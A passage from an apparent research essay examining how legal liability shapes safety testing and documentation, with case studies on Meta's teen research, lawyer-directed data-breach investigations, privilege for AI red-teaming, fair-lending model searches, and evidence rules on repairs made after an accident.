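Meta denies that it has cut back on research. When Zuckerberg's email became public, Stone said Meta was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and had used it to develop teen accounts with built-in protections. Meta also points to its work with outside academics on the 2020 US election. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta stressed that it could not restrict the academics' findings, favourable or not. The journalism magazine CJR reported that Meta put $20 million into the project, and that it had disabled the accounts of some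 researchers who tried to collect their own data. The election project is an example of openness, but it concerned politics and began before Haugen's leak, so it is weak evidence of how Meta later treated research on teenagers.

If Meta did cut back on this research, cost is the least supported explanation. Its executives refused to spend money on well-being, but the requests were mainly for work to reduce harms that Meta had already measured. In April 2019, one executive asked Zuckerberg for 24 more staff to work on problems such as compulsive use. Mosseri replied, "I don't see us funding this from Instagram any time soon," and the company did not fund the positions. Clegg made two more requests in 2021, and Zuckerberg answered neither. Meta had paid for the studies but would not pay for all of the remedies, which is the kind of decision that a duty to adopt safer alternatives is meant to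 punish.

Publicity is the best-supported explanation for the 2021 reorganisation. It may also have contributed to the end of Project Mercury, although Meta's methodological explanation could also be true. From November 2022 onward, the best-supported explanation is liability, when Meta was already facing the consolidated lawsuits and its lawyers were telling researchers what to remove.

The effects of publicity and litigation are hard to separate, because a finding that embarrasses Meta in a newspaper will also embarrass it in front of a jury. But Zuckerberg was questioning the value of the research more than a year before the advice in the four documents. A rule that kept such studies out of court would have given the lawyers less reason to interfere in 2022, but it would have done little about the newspaper story that prompted Zuckerberg's email.

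## Security breach investigations run by lawyers

After a company is hacked, it usually hires a forensic firm to find out how the hackers got in and how to keep them out. In the United States, a lawyer often hires and directs the investigators, partly so that the company can claim privilege over what they write. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020.

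*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about this arrangement. The interviews covered people who handle breaches for thousands of companies, whereas the four Meta documents recorded lawyers' advice at one company. The interviews are the most direct evidence that fear of legal discovery changes what technical staff write down.

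### Why Capital One lost its report

In July 2019, the bank Capital One confirmed that someone had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security firm Mandiant to investigate at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise first. When customers sued and asked for the report, Capital One claimed work-product protection.

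In 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). Everyone agreed that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant began its investigation. But the bank also had to show that, without the threat of lawsuits, Mandiant would have written a substantially different report or none at all. It couldn't, because it had already hired Mandiant to investigate any breach, and the contract it signed with the lawyers promised the same services as the one it had signed in January 2019. The bank paid Mandiant first from a fund for "business critical" expenses and then from its cybersecurity budget, and later relabelled the cybersecurity payments as legal costs. The report also went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant, which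 suggested to the court that the bank needed it for business.

Much of what counted against Capital One was good security practice. Keeping investigators on retainer can help a company respond faster, and sharing their findings widely can help it fix more. The bank warned that the ruling would push companies to drop their retainers or to hire unfamiliar investigators after a breach. The court answered that companies could protect legal work by using different vendors, contracts or teams. The next day, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) suggested steps companies could take before a breach to strengthen a later claim of protection.

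In 2021, two federal courts refused to protect investigation reports from disclosure. The law firm Clark Hill had shared its report with its own IT staff and the FBI. Investigators for the convenience-store chain Rutter's had worked alongside its IT staff and given the company their report directly. The credit bureau Experian had kept its report secret in a 2017 ruling, partly because its internal response team never received the full version. A company therefore has a better claim to secrecy if it keeps the report from the people who would repair its systems.

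### Fewer reports and thinner ones

A company can satisfy the courts by running two parallel investigations, one for the business and one for its lawyers. Target did this after a breach in 2013, and a court protected the lawyers' investigation. But Target had a special reason to run two, because the payment card industry's rules required an independent investigation whose results Target had to share. The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought a second investigation too expensive, and none of them used one to protect privilege.

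All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. One lawyer recalled getting written reports about 75 percent of the time before the Capital One ruling and at most 25 percent of the time afterwards.

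Lawyers were most willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so companies keep the fewest records of the breaches they could learn the most from. One lawyer said some findings were "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing".

Lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to say a server was vulnerable. Some of this editing was reasonable, since early theories about a breach often turn out to be wrong, and one preliminary report had accused a company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance". But a server's vulnerability is a plain fact that the company's engineers need to know.

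The lawyers' handling of recommendations is the closest parallel to the disincentive claim. One lawyer described investigators who arrive with nine ideas for improving a client's security. If the client adopts three and a later attack succeeds because the client skipped one of the others, the list proves that the client knew of a safer option and rejected it. The lawyer therefore tells investigators to keep their ideas out of the report. Another lawyer gave the same reason, imagining a plaintiff who argues that the company's own expert had told it what to do.

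Many of these lawyers thought it was enough to pass on the recommendations orally. Investigators and some other lawyers disagreed. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the employee who hears the advice may soon leave. IT managers also lose a document they could have used to persuade executives to pay for better security. When lawyers summarise the findings in their own memos, which courts are more likely to protect, they sometimes get the technical details wrong.

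The lawyers' control can affect the investigation as well as the record. Investigators depend on a small number of law firms for much of their work and were wary of suggesting tests the lawyers had not requested. One said that some evidence might no longer exist by the time a request for information had gone through the lawyers.

### Tests before a breach

Companies also audit their security and stage mock attacks before any breach occurs. These tests are the nearest equivalent to an AI developer's routine safety experiments, and courts rarely protect them. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its 2013 and 2014 audits, arguing that lawyers had supervised them. A court ruled that the audits were "normal business functions" and that the lawyers' supervision made no difference.

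Most of the people interviewed thought fear of discovery was more a theoretical than a real deterrent to testing, because the benefits of preventing a breach were much greater than the risk that an audit would later help a plaintiff. Companies have the least protection here, so any deterrent effect should be most visible. A few lawyers did worry that some clients were testing less. More of them described changing the record, such as removing alarming red labels from an assessment or telling the testers to leave their report in draft.

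The study therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that liability discourages recording than to the claim that it discourages testing. The finding about testing may not carry over fully to AI. A company that finds a security flaw in its own network protects itself from ransom demands and lost business. When a chatbot gives a dangerous reply, most of the harm falls on the user and the user's family, so the developer has less to gain from finding the problem.

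### How much the interviews can prove

Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each between 2020 and 2022. They interviewed lawyers at 70 percent of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, so they covered the specialists well. They did not interview companies' general counsel, and they found some participants through recommendations from others. Because recording made people uncomfortable, the researchers took notes instead and then sent every participant a summary to check.

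The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it. They had no comparison group, such as similar breaches in a country without American-style discovery, and their evidence about practice before 2020 relies on interviewees' memories. Written reports may also have become rarer for other reasons. One investigator said that only the most sophisticated clients still asked for them, which could mean that smaller companies didn't want to pay. The study also didn't measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches later.

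The lawyers' statements are still strong evidence of their own conduct. The lawyers had little reason to invent a practice that some of them thought was bad for security, and the investigators they instructed described the same practice.

The interviews are weaker evidence that the lawyers' caution makes sense for their clients. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that specialist law firms exaggerate the danger because doing so keeps them in charge of investigations. If they are right, how much companies write down depends partly on who advises them, and companies could keep fewer records even where the legal risk is small.

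### Advice to put AI red-teaming under privilege

Some lawyers now recommend a similar arrangement for AI. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke observe that good red-teaming leaves "a considerable paper trail", and that companies have a reason not to create one if it might help their opponents in court. They advise companies to have outside lawyers run separate tests for specific legal risks, such as copyright infringement or discrimination. They also recommend that a different team do the ordinary testing, and that as few people as possible see the lawyers' results.

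ITLawCo's *Securing AI with red teaming legal privilege and governance* similarly tells companies to involve lawyers from the start and label the findings as privileged. The label alone would achieve little, since Capital One's contract with Mandiant had also put the lawyers in charge and that did not protect the report. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Rules Some AI Chats Are Not Protected by Legal Privilege* tells clients who want work-product protection to create documents with AI tools only when their lawyers direct them to, and not to create them when in doubt.

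This evidence shows what lawyers recommend, but not what AI laboratories do. The lawyers would also earn fees if companies followed their advice. Eichen and colleagues note that no court had ruled on privilege for AI red-teaming. They base their approach on Target's parallel investigation, which hardly anyone in cybersecurity seems to have copied. AI developers might find it more practical, because rerunning a set of prompts costs much less than investigating a breach a second time.

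Ablations would be much harder to protect. A developer runs them to improve its models whether or not anyone sues, so they fail the test in the Capital One case. Asking a lawyer to supervise would not help, as Premera discovered. A lawyer could commission a separate ablation to answer a legal question, but retraining a large model just to obtain a privileged copy of the result could be very expensive. Applied to the hypothetical chatbot developer, the court decisions suggest roughly these results:

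| Record | Would a court protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of prompts and replies | Almost certainly not | The software makes them in the ordinary course of business |
| An ablation run to choose a training method | Almost certainly not | The developer would have run it anyway |
| Tests that outside lawyers commission to advise on discrimination law | Probably, if few people see the results | Legal advice is the main purpose |
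| A comparison of the two versions that lawyers commission after the family sues | Probably, if engineers did not need it for the next release | The developer made it because of the lawsuit |
| The same comparison, sent to everyone who works on the chatbot | Doubtful | Wide circulation suggests a business purpose |

The facts in a protected report are not protected, and Eichen and colleagues note that the other side can question employees who learned those facts only from the report. But without the report, the chatbot user's family might not know that anyone had compared the two versions.

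Privilege also limits how a developer can use good results, because courts do not let a company rely on the favourable part of a privileged investigation while withholding the rest. OpenAI cited its testing in its defence against the Raine family, and a developer that wanted to do the same would have trouble keeping those tests secret. Publishing a summary of privileged results can also expose the rest of them, so Eichen and colleagues think it safest to tell regulators and the public nothing about them, or as little as possible. A developer that followed this advice could test its models just as thoroughly, but outsiders would know less about them.

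The advice to limit who reads a report could do more damage inside the company. The chatbot engineer's report was useful because the managers who decided on the release could read it. Eichen and colleagues would let employees who deal with the legal risks read such a report. That group could include those managers, but probably not an engineer on another product who is about to make the same mistake.

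### More secrecy in exchange for disclosure

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for everything a company writes in response to a breach, whether or not a lawyer is involved. It would cover messages among the company's own technical staff, and the company could share its findings with insurers, regulators and business partners without losing the privilege. Companies could then choose investigators for their skill and circulate the full report.

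They also suggest extending a federal rule of evidence that stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. A company could then strengthen its passwords after a breach without worrying that a jury would treat the change as an admission of negligence. The rule would not cover recommendations the company rejected, which its lawyers fear most, so those would still need the privilege.

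One objection to the proposed privilege is that injured people would lose some of their best evidence. Capital One's customers obtained an expert account of how the bank's defences had failed under present law, but the privilege would have let the bank withhold it from them even after sending it to 50 employees and four regulators.

Schwarcz and colleagues take the objection seriously and would require companies to disclose more in return. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government, and one option is to extend it to every severe breach. But the company would still choose what to investigate, and plaintiffs couldn't obtain an analysis it hadn't run. A more ambitious option is to have an independent party, or automatic tools, preserve server logs and copies of disks for plaintiffs to examine. Plaintiffs would then have the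 raw evidence, but might need to pay an expert to repeat work the company's investigators had already done.

The proposed privilege and disclosure duty depend on each other. If legislators created only the privilege, companies might learn more from breaches, but victims might find it harder to prove negligence. Companies would have good reason to lobby for the privilege alone.

The privilege would not cover tests run before a breach. Earlier proposals for a broader cybersecurity privilege would have protected those tests too, but Schwarcz and colleagues found too little evidence that discovery discourages such testing to justify hiding it from plaintiffs. By the same reasoning, the chatbot engineer's six pages would remain available to the family, because the engineer wrote them before anyone was hurt. In some other fields, legislators have gone further and created privileges that protect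 certain safety reviews.

### Whether AI insurance will repeat the pattern

Insurers helped put lawyers in charge of breach investigations. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that many of the emergency telephone numbers on cyber insurance policies connect to a law firm. Insurers almost never see a written report, although it could show them which precautions work. They usually accept this because a report could help someone sue the customer, which the insurer would have to pay for, and because demanding one might drive customers to a competitor. One underwriter said that when the company had to overhaul its approach to ransomware in 2020, the changes came from the underwriter's own understanding and "not from real data".

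AI insurers are now deciding how much of this system to copy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends copying much of it, including having lawyers coordinate the response, and adding technical specialists who can diagnose and contain a failing AI system. It says there is no reason to expect that findings will not be buried in AI as they have been in cyber insurance. It mainly recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. It also recommends that AI standards require the logs investigators would need.

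Insurers can obtain records by withholding payment. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it saw the forensic report, and the client handed it over. But a company that needs a report to collect on its insurance would have written it even if nobody had sued. Under the reasoning in the Capital One case, that would probably let plaintiffs obtain the report, and lawyers would again have a reason to keep detail out of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also asks governments to change discovery rules so that companies benefit less from hiding incident data.

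Two of the researchers behind the breach study turned to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). They wrote after California had passed a law that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, instead of one focused on liability. In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, a writer who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also has a lead author who works for that company, so both writers have a commercial interest in the success of AI insurance.

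*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes whether insurers have the potential to improve an industry's overall safety from whether conditions allow them to realise it. Conditions seem to have stopped cyber insurers. They had a financial interest in preventing breaches, but the companies' lawyers kept from them the information they needed to do so.

Malpractice insurers did better in anaesthesia. After premiums rose in the 1970s, they and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a project that pooled confidential claims data and worked out what had gone wrong. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for safer practice. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that many experts consider the project a major cause, although drugs and equipment also improved over those years.

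The anaesthetists' project used claims that had closed, so a candid account of a mistake could do much less harm in court. AI insurers could also wait for claims to close, but claims data can take more than a year to reach the people who set safety standards, and by then developers may have replaced the model that caused the harm.

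## Lending models and the search for less discriminatory alternatives

Lawyers who manage security breaches often tell investigators not to list improvements that a client might reject. By contrast, American consumer lending regulators for years expected lenders to look for less harmful versions of their credit models and to write down how they chose between them.

This expectation came from disparate-impact doctrine, under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because of its effects. Two federal laws apply to lending: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages. Both also forbid disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

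*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that the plaintiff in a disparate-impact case must first show that the lender's model disadvantages a protected group. The lender can answer that the model meets a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need.

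That alternative resembles the reasonable alternative design in product liability. The plaintiff has to show that it existed, but not that the lender knew about it. As with product designs, a lender that doesn't search for alternatives gains no defence, but its failure to search leaves the plaintiff with less evidence. Employment law is closer to a duty to adopt a known option, because it makes a practice illegal if the plaintiff demonstrates an alternative and the employer "refuses to adopt" it.

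The law is unclear about how good the alternative must be. Some courts in employment cases have required it to be "equally effective", while housing regulators rejected that standard as too strict. When the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) investigated the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, it named three alternatives to their pricing policies, all of which would have cost the lenders interest revenue.

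### Five models and one file

Two credit models can be equally accurate and still approve different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose one model wrongly rejects ten reliable Black borrowers and five reliable white borrowers, while another wrongly rejects five reliable Black borrowers and ten reliable white borrowers. Both make 15 mistakes, but the second is less harmful to Black borrowers. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that, because of model multiplicity, an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists.

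Suppose a lender has the records of 40,000 past borrowers, 32,000 white and 8,000 Black, and knows who repaid. It trains five models and checks whom each would have approved. The adverse impact ratio is the Black approval rate divided by the white approval rate, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. By a traditional rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning.

| Model | Correct predictions | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Adverse impact ratio |
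|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the lender's first choice | 85.0% | 80% | 56% | 0.70 |
| B: drops one input | 84.9% | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| C: uses different training settings | 84.8% | 79% | 67% | 0.85 |
| D: drops six inputs | 83.0% | 76% | 70% | 0.92 |
| E: adds an input | 85.0% | 81% | 55% | 0.68 |

Model C would approve 880 more Black borrowers and 320 fewer white borrowers than model A, and it would make 80 more mistakes. If an average mistake costs $3,000, switching from A to C would cost the lender $6 per borrower, and switching to D would cost $60 per borrower.

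Whether the lender has a less discriminatory alternative depends on how much accuracy it must give up. If it must give up none, it has no such alternative, because only E is as accurate as A and E has a wider gap. If it must accept a 1 percent loss, B and C qualify, and at 5 percent D does too.

If the lender keeps A, a plaintiff can use the table to show that a less discriminatory model existed, what the lender would have had to give up to use it, and that the lender knew about it. Black, Koepke and colleagues point out that a rejected model might be such evidence. But the file can also help the lender. The result for D shows that the lender would have had to give up a lot to reduce the gap further, and a long list of failed candidates would suggest that it could not easily have done better.

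The lender could instead train all five models and never calculate the approval rates. There would then be no proof that it knew about the gap. But if it saved the models, a plaintiff's expert who obtained them and the borrowers' records could calculate the rates. The hypothetical chatbot developer would gain more by skipping its simulated conversations about suicide, because an outsider would have to design and run that test from scratch.

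### The self-test privilege

In 1996, Congress created a privilege to encourage lenders to test themselves for discrimination, and the Federal Reserve Board (1997) wrote the first rules. The current rule is the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, part of Regulation B, which implements ECOA.

A self-test must be voluntary, and the lender must design and use it specifically to check compliance with ECOA. It must also produce facts that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. For example, a lender might send pairs of fictitious applicants to a branch and compare how the staff treat them, or survey people who applied for mortgages. If a test meets these conditions, the privilege covers the results, the analysis and the drafts.

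The official commentary expressly excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files from the privilege, so the five-model comparison, which uses past borrowers' records, almost certainly isn't covered. The lender also ran the comparison partly to choose a model, and the privilege covers only the part of a test that checks compliance. A search that a regulator orders would also fail to qualify because it isn't voluntary.

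The privilege requires a lender to address the cause and effects of any violation that a self-test shows more likely than not occurred. The lender must offer relief to any real applicant whom the test identifies as a probable victim, but it doesn't have to search its old files for others. Taking these steps does not count as admitting a violation. By contrast, the privilege that Schwarcz and colleagues propose for breach investigations relies on disclosure to protect victims.

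A lender loses the self-test privilege if it voluntarily discloses any of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public, or if it uses them to defend itself. It also loses the privilege if it can't produce required records that a judge needs to decide whether the privilege applies, which gives it a reason to write its self-tests down.

Even when the privilege is valid, plaintiffs can learn that a test took place, when, and by what method. Once a court has found a violation, they can use the results to argue for a larger penalty or a better remedy. The privilege also doesn't apply in lawsuits brought only under state law, though the lender can ask the judge to limit disclosure of the results. When the rules were new, the trade publication BankersOnline complained that the protection covered little and was very hard to qualify for.

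### What examiners and Upstart's monitor found

CFPB examiners could inspect a lender's models without waiting for a complaint. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), examiners found some credit card lenders had not searched adequately for less discriminatory models. The examiners then searched for alternatives themselves, using open-source debiasing methods. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that seemed able to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

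Some auto lenders used more than a thousand inputs. They kept any input that appeared to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, even when it might also predict a borrower's race or another protected characteristic. The examiners told the lenders to search for alternatives and told the card lenders to document the candidates and the reasons for their choices.

These examinations are good evidence that lenders were missing alternatives that a regulator could find with free tools, but they do not show why. Fear of creating a file of rejected models would lead a lender to search too little, but so would indifference or reliance on an old method. The CFPB also did not say how many lenders it had examined, or whether any had adopted a less discriminatory model.

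The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, whose machine-learning model assesses loan applicants using information such as their education. In February 2020, an advocacy group reported that lenders like Upstart might disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges, and several senators wrote to the company. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

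Relman Colfax's final report as monitor, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes a significant gap in approvals for Black applicants. The monitor searched combinations of inputs and training settings and found a model that it thought would probably have been a viable alternative. Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended a method for future searches instead of that model.

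Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It agreed to look for alternatives whenever the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.90, although, because of the cost, it planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio was below 0.80. But it rejected the monitor's standard for deciding when an alternative was accurate enough.

The monitor asked whether the alternative's accuracy fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's accuracy, while Upstart measured the difference between the two models directly. These methods could give opposite answers in the invented example. With 40,000 borrowers, the margin of error on A's accuracy is about 0.35 percentage points either way, so C falls inside the range. But if A and C give different predictions for 1,400 borrowers and A is right about 740 of them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance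 only about 3 percent of the time, so the lender could fairly say that C is less accurate. The monitor replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter, as a cost of $6 per borrower might be in this example.

Upstart argued that its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible, because its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor found mixed evidence about the effect on Upstart's business and conceded that a court might side with the company. But it warned that if lenders insist that an alternative be exactly as accurate as the original model, they will rarely adopt one, and their testing risks becoming "window-dressing".

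The dispute also qualifies the claim that equally accurate alternatives almost always exist. Black, Koepke and colleagues count two models as equally accurate if the difference in their accuracy falls within some threshold. Relman Colfax found that alternatives often score slightly worse, since developers have already tuned the original model for the chosen measure. Alternatives may therefore be easy to find under a threshold like the monitor's but rare under a stricter one.

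After public criticism, Upstart gave outsiders unusual access to its model and let them publish what they found, despite the threat of liability. The monitor suspected that many other companies would have refused. Upstart's position suggests another way to avoid a duty to adopt less discriminatory alternatives. A lender can search thoroughly and document everything, but set its accuracy standard so high that no model it rejects counts as an alternative.

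### Why lenders document their searches

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model* to find out what lenders do without a public monitor. Every participant who worked for a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for compliance. Many said they searched for less discriminatory models when a test revealed a disparity.

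The lenders differed greatly in how hard they looked for less discriminatory models. Most participants mainly described removing one input at a time and retraining the model, a method that several thought no longer worked for complex models. A few described generating thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. Some companies accepted no loss of performance.

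Participants said regulators' examinations influenced this work much more than lawsuits did. One bank lawyer said regulators expected lenders to search for alternatives and document their searches, and that the bank did so more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because of litigation. When a lender wanted to use a model with a disparate impact, it often prepared a memo for regulators. One participant said the memo would list any viable alternatives and explain why the lender hadn't adopted them.

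That memo contains exactly what breach lawyers keep out of investigators' reports. The practices probably differ because an examiner visits regularly and may penalize a lender that has no record, whereas a plaintiff may never sue. Examinations are also confidential, which Black, Bogen and colleagues think can encourage lenders to be candid.

Keeping records did not guarantee safer models. An engineer explained that an executive could decide an alternative was not worth the cost and accept the legal risk. Other participants described "defensive documentation", in which the team's main task was to justify the existing model. If a regulator accepts such documentation, it may get complete records without the models improving much.

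The interviews also describe lenders that skipped tests because nobody demanded them, rather than because they feared the results. One lawyer's firm often didn't test its credit models because it was confident it could justify them as common practice and wasn't sure what it would change. Some firms tested for disparities by race and sex but not by other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

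Fear of the law more clearly affected what lenders let their engineers know. Many lenders keep racial data away from the people who build models, because they worry that using it would count as disparate treatment. An engineer at one firm said developers would be told to change a model without seeing the analysis that had found the problem. Another firm let developers use an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, so that they could not work out borrowers' race from the results. Such rules make the search for alternatives slower and less effective, but the lenders adopted them to avoid liability for using race rather than for rejecting an alternative.

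The evidence closest to the disincentive claim is one lawyer's opinion that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. Black, Bogen and colleagues quote no one who abandoned a search for fear that a plaintiff would obtain the records. However, they interviewed nobody from smaller lenders, and participants may have been reluctant to describe such a decision.

### The federal retreat

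In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. The CFPB (2026) published a final rule on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) explains that the rule removes the "effects test" from Regulation B and declares that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them in opposition.

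The rule changes what the CFPB will enforce but does not settle what ECOA means. Black, Bogen and colleagues write that courts have consistently found the statute itself prohibits disparate impact. It is unclear whether courts will now accept the CFPB's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The rule also does not amend the Fair Housing Act, under which mortgage lenders face separate liability.

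On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued in federal court in Massachusetts to challenge the rule. NCLC, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

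States can also impose disparate-impact liability under their own laws. New Jersey recently adopted a rule that does so, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the rule stands, lenders there will still have a legal reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives. But the federal self-test privilege won't protect them in a lawsuit brought only under New Jersey law, so the privilege becomes less useful as enforcement moves to the states.

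The retreat could test the disincentive claim. As the risk of liability falls, lenders should search more if they had been holding back for fear of creating a file of rejected models, and less if they searched mainly because examiners expected it. The interviews suggest they will search less. The bank lawyer who worried about examinations said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

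Nobody appears to have measured what lenders actually did. The interviews took place before the rule was final, and the CFPB has since given up the examinations that exposed inadequate searches in 2025. The agency had already said, before it proposed the rule, that it would not pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence".

Other changes would make it harder to compare lenders' records from before and after the rule. Burlingham notes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* that federal banking agencies also adopted more flexible guidance on managing model risk. Banks may therefore document their models less for reasons unrelated to discrimination. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) predicts that legal risk will shift toward how lenders make and document loan decisions. A lender could respond by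 keeping better records of why it rejected each applicant but stop looking for a model that would reject fewer of them.

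## Legal protection for safety reviews in aviation, hospitals and environmental audits

The privilege for lenders' self-tests is one of several American rules that protect organisations from the legal consequences of their own safety work. If fear of liability stops organisations from looking for dangers or recording them, reducing that fear should lead them to do more of both.

### Repairs after an accident

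Suppose a guest falls on a hotel's stairs and the hotel then installs a handrail. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, the guest can't use the handrail to prove that the hotel was negligent. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a repair is weak proof of fault, because a careful owner might also make one after a pure accident. It gave more weight to a second reason, that courts should not discourage people from making things safer.

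The guest can still mention the handrail for other purposes, such as showing that one was feasible if the hotel claims that nobody could have fitted it. Since 1997 the rule has expressly covered claims about defective products, but it applies only to changes that a company makes after the injury that led to the lawsuit. If a company improves a machine in June and an older unit injures someone in July, that person can tell the jury about the improvement.

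In the chatbot example, if the developer switched everyone to the cautious version after the user's death, the family couldn't use the switch to prove that the old version was defective, but they could still use the engineer's earlier report. The rule also gives little protection to studies that a company makes after an accident, because they generally don't count as remedial measures, according to the legal treatise section *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. Massachusetts courts go further and exclude the results of a defendant's investigation into an accident, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts.

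California's highest court doubted that large manufacturers respond to a rule that keeps evidence of repairs out of court. Darrell Ault was a passenger in an International Harvester Scout when it plunged 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. He blamed its aluminium gearbox, and the company switched to malleable iron three years later. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the Supreme Court of California upheld a $700,000 verdict from a jury that had heard about the switch. The court held that the state's version of the rule did not cover strict liability. It also thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would leave a defect in place, and risk innumerable further lawsuits, just to avoid having a repair used as evidence against it.

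Suppose a manufacturer faces one $700,000 lawsuit, and evidence of a repair would raise its chance of losing by 20 percentage points, which would cost it $140,000 on average. If keeping the old part in production would lead to five more such lawsuits, each with an even chance of success, waiting would cost $1.75 million, so the company makes the repair. But if it already faced 15 lawsuits, the evidence would cost it $2.1 million, and it might wait. The court's argument is therefore strongest when a company expects many future sales and few customers have already been injured.

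Justice Clark dissented, mainly because juries might misread the evidence. Carmakers make hundreds of changes every year, many to cut costs or increase sales, and a jury that hears about only one may treat it as an admission of fault. Minnesota's courts also exclude later repairs in design-defect cases, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*. Comparing states with different rules is a poor way to test which side is right about manufacturers, because a company that sells one design nationwide can't easily improve it only in states where the law is favourable.

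The *Ault* majority cited no measurements of how manufacturers behave. In the Gilead case 52 years later, the same court's majority predicted that fear of lawsuits would change what companies test, and it cited no such measurements either.

### Why judges refused a general privilege

Some organisations asked judges to protect their analysis as well as their repairs. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington let a hospital withhold the minutes of staff meetings from a dead patient's estate. Lawyers then argued for a general "self-critical analysis" privilege covering an organisation's candid and confidential reviews of its own conduct. In *Reichhold Chemicals v. Textron* (1994, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter, 1995), a federal court in Florida based this privilege on the same policy as Rule 407.

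In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to recognize a privilege for safety reviews that companies routinely carry out before an accident. Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, had injured his back when he slipped, he said, on leaking oil. The cruise line withheld most of the minutes of the ship's safety committee, and a jury decided that the company had not been negligent. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial. The judges reasoned that companies will nearly always carry out these reviews anyway, because they want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger. As evidence, they pointed out that carmakers had kept testing after the *Grimshaw* verdict against Ford.

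That observation is compatible with Viscusi's claim that carmakers gave up economic studies of safety, because a company can keep running crash tests while it stops writing down what a fix would cost and how many lives it would save. The judges gave no figures for either activity.

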